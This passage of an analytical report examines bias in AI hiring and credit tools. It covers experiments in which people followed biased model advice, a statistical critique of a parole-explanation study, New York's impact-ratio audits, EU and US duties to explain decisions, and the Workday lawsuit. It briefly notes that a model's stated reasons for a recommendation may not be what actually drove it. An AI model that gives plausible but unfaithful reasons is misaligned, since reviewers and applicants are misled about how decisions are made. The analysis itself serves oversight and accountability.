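Participants departed significantly from the advice only when its bias was severe, and even then they usually followed it. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions. Taking an implicit association test beforehand seemed to make choices up to 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

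The 90% is how often White men filled both of their possible places, not their share of all the places. They filled one the rest of the time, so about 95% of them reached the interview, compared with 55% of the other qualified men, which is still a large difference between equally good candidates.

Participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, because they had no strong reason to prefer any of the four. They might have resisted a recommendation to interview someone plainly worse. But shortlisting for "fit" often means choosing among applicants with no strong reason to prefer one, as with the eleven qualified applicants at the architecture firm, and that is when a reviewer has the least basis for disagreeing with the model. In an article for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

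### Does a warning about bias help?

Wilson and colleagues did not warn participants that the advice might be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 48 laypeople, who decided whether to grant parole to invented prisoners. The researchers built the prisoners' profiles from COMPAS records and gave Black and white prisoners, and men and women, the same criminal histories and rate of reoffending.

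Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and some with a recommendation and a chart. Neither came from a real model. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts. A red line on the chart was meant to show how strongly the model's errors favoured one ethnic group. Bars were meant to show how much each piece of information, such as earlier crimes, contributed to that bias, and a pop-up note described the consequences.

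Daish and colleagues measured each participant's bias as the absolute difference in accuracy between two groups of prisoners. The average difference fell sharply when participants had advice and fell again when they had the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. This creates the same problem as Lukk's dollar gaps, because an absolute difference based on fewer decisions contains more noise. Someone who is right 60% of the time, whatever the prisoner's race, and who judges *n* prisoners from each group will show an average gap of about

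expected gap from noise ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

| Condition | Prisoners per group | Gap expected from noise (points) | Observed gap by race | Observed gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 28 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With advice | 8 | 20 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and chart | 16 | 14 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Participants with no bias would have produced almost the same improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The gap between the sexes also fell as much as the gap between races, although the charts dealt only with ethnicity, and noise would easily explain that. Comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition would settle the matter.

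The other reported benefit has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% when they had the chart. But half of the prisoners reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of their denials. The 45% is an average across participants, and those who denied parole only once or twice probably pulled it down.

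Two measures are less affected by this problem, and neither showed a clear benefit from the chart. Participants agreed with the advice 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant difference. Ignoring the advice would have produced agreement of about 50%, so people gave some weight to recommendations that were no better than chance. They also found the tool harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without it.

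### Explanations of a model and explanations of a decision

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wilson and colleagues give good evidence that people adopt the bias in advice they receive, but there is little evidence from the parole experiment that a chart prevents this. Neither experiment tested the explanation employers are most likely to see, a sentence or two about why the model preferred one applicant.

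A reviewer who handles five CVs can't see a bias that shows up only across hundreds of them. A record of how often the model recommends men and women can reveal it. The reason given for a single recommendation can't provide that comparison, and it may be accurate without being what changed the decision, as with Claude's two arguments about the same debts. It can even make the review less effective by giving the reviewer something sensible to agree with. Daish and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and others in which people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate.

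So an explanation probably helps most when it lets the reviewer compare cases, and does the most harm when it only makes one case sound convincing. This is an inference from separate studies. A direct test would repeat the shortlisting experiment with three groups of reviewers. One group would see only the biased advice, another would also see a plausible reason for each choice, and the third would see the advice with the model's past recommendation rates by race.

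Even a reviewer who has those rates won't know which recommendations to overturn unless someone reruns each case with the suspect detail changed.

### Impact ratios and New York's audits

New York City requires employers to collect some of this comparative evidence. Under its Local Law 144, as Guey and colleagues note, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the results are public. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

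impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The severely biased advice in the shortlisting experiment led to a ratio of about 0.58 in well-paid jobs (55% / 95%).

For tools that give scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. They report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require auditors to test for bias by age or disability.

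The ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead. If a tool selects 30% of 100 women and 40% of 100 men, the difference could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. High selection rates can also make a ten-point gap look small, as GPT-3.5-turbo's high approval rate did with its race gap. A tool that selects 80% of women and 90% of men has a ratio of 0.89, which passes, even though it rejects women at twice the rate of men. And if an employer interviews only the top 5%, a ratio based on the median may miss a bias among the highest scores.

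Enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day and a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the state comptroller. City officials had found one problem at 32 companies. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

### What the ratio misses when the criterion is "fit"

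In US law, an employer can defend a practice that has an unequal effect by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. Suppose the ratio for women is 0.75 because the job requires a heavy goods licence, which fewer of the women hold. The employer can defend that requirement by showing that the job involves driving lorries. If the ratio is instead 0.75 because the model prefers people who "fit", nobody knows what the employer would have to defend, because the ratio doesn't show which idea of fit is responsible or whether it is reasonable.

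A good ratio proves even less. A name swap can miss a preference against lacrosse players, and so can the ratio if equal shares of men and women play lacrosse. A model might also penalise Maria for her years of caring but give other women higher scores for the way they write. The ratio could then be 1 even though Maria is left off the list.

Pooling data from several employers can also hide preferences, as it did for gender in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Auditors can compute a ratio only for recorded traits, and a list of applicants rarely shows who grew up poor, speaks a dialect or looks after a parent. Paired audits can test the effect of such traits, though their results depend on the format of the test.

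### Duties to explain a decision

European law gives more weight to reasons. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems used in employment and credit assessment as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under the Act, those people should also remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the participants who thought poorly of the advice they received often followed it anyway.

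These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the new starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. The amendment also makes bias testing easier by extending the legal basis for processing certain personal data for that purpose (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

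Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of its main elements and of the part a high-risk system played in it. The right covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect is uncertain until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

Older EU data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A formula alone would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.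 If the credit company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's right.

That suggestion resembles a paired audit of a single case, since it involves identifying what would have changed the outcome. It is much harder to make up a plausible answer to that question than to make up plausible reasons for a decision. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, and a company may argue that its decisions fall outside the rule because a human reviews them.

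In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific, principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But an applicant who reads "debts too high for income" can check only the debts, not whether the lender approved someone else with the same ones. US law has no general equivalent for job applicants, who may hear nothing from the employer.

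### What the Workday case has decided so far

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, and employers rejected him every time. Some rejections came almost at once or in the middle of the night, according to HR Dive, so he inferred that they were automatic. He sued Workday in 2023. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the case the first of its kind to challenge AI screening software so broadly.

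No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin's rulings concern which claims may go ahead. In 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump, she accepted that Workday could plausibly count as an "agent" of the employers that use it, because they had allegedly handed it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) states that this early stage needs only substantial allegations, which the court can re-examine once both sides have exchanged evidence. In March 2026 she held that the federal law on age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees.

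On 22 June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, on her reading, Workday can be liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not liable. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

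She also let a disability claim continue, which alleges that such tools can screen people out based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. If the claim reaches trial, a court may have to consider how a preference against career gaps, like the one that kept Maria off the shortlist, affects people who have been ill.

The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday denies all the allegations and says that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

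More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the group there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

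That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people join such a case after employers reject them. They would report rejections from both sets of employers even if the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants. But Workday also points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for the people at the centre of the claim. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

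### Do these duties reward formal compliance?

The best argument for legal duties is that applicants can't find this kind of bias on their own. Reuters reports that there has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, and experts suggest this is partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them. A duty to tell applicants, keep records and publish rates creates evidence that would otherwise not exist. It also gives software companies a reason to test their products before a court makes them. Connecticut has gone further and, according to Mills, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

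Critics can reply that each duty is easy to avoid or meet superficially. New York's law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer may decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters are involved. The recruiters may then do whatever the tool recommends, as most participants did in the shortlisting experiment. A lender required to give reasons can cite ones that are true of the applicant but did not decide the case. An employer can publish a poor impact ratio and change nothing, because New York's law only requires it to publish the ratio.

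This criticism is strongest for duties that require only a reviewer or a reason, because a biased process can easily supply either. Duties to compare cases are harder to meet without learning something. For decisions without written criteria, the most promising of these is the EU court's suggestion about changed data, though it would still depend on someone choosing the right detail to change.

Comparisons of groups can become a formality too. Suppose an employer shortlists 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, mainly because its model marks down career gaps. The employer could relax an unrelated requirement so that two more women without gaps get through. This would raise the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.75 to 0.8, but the model would still reject carers.
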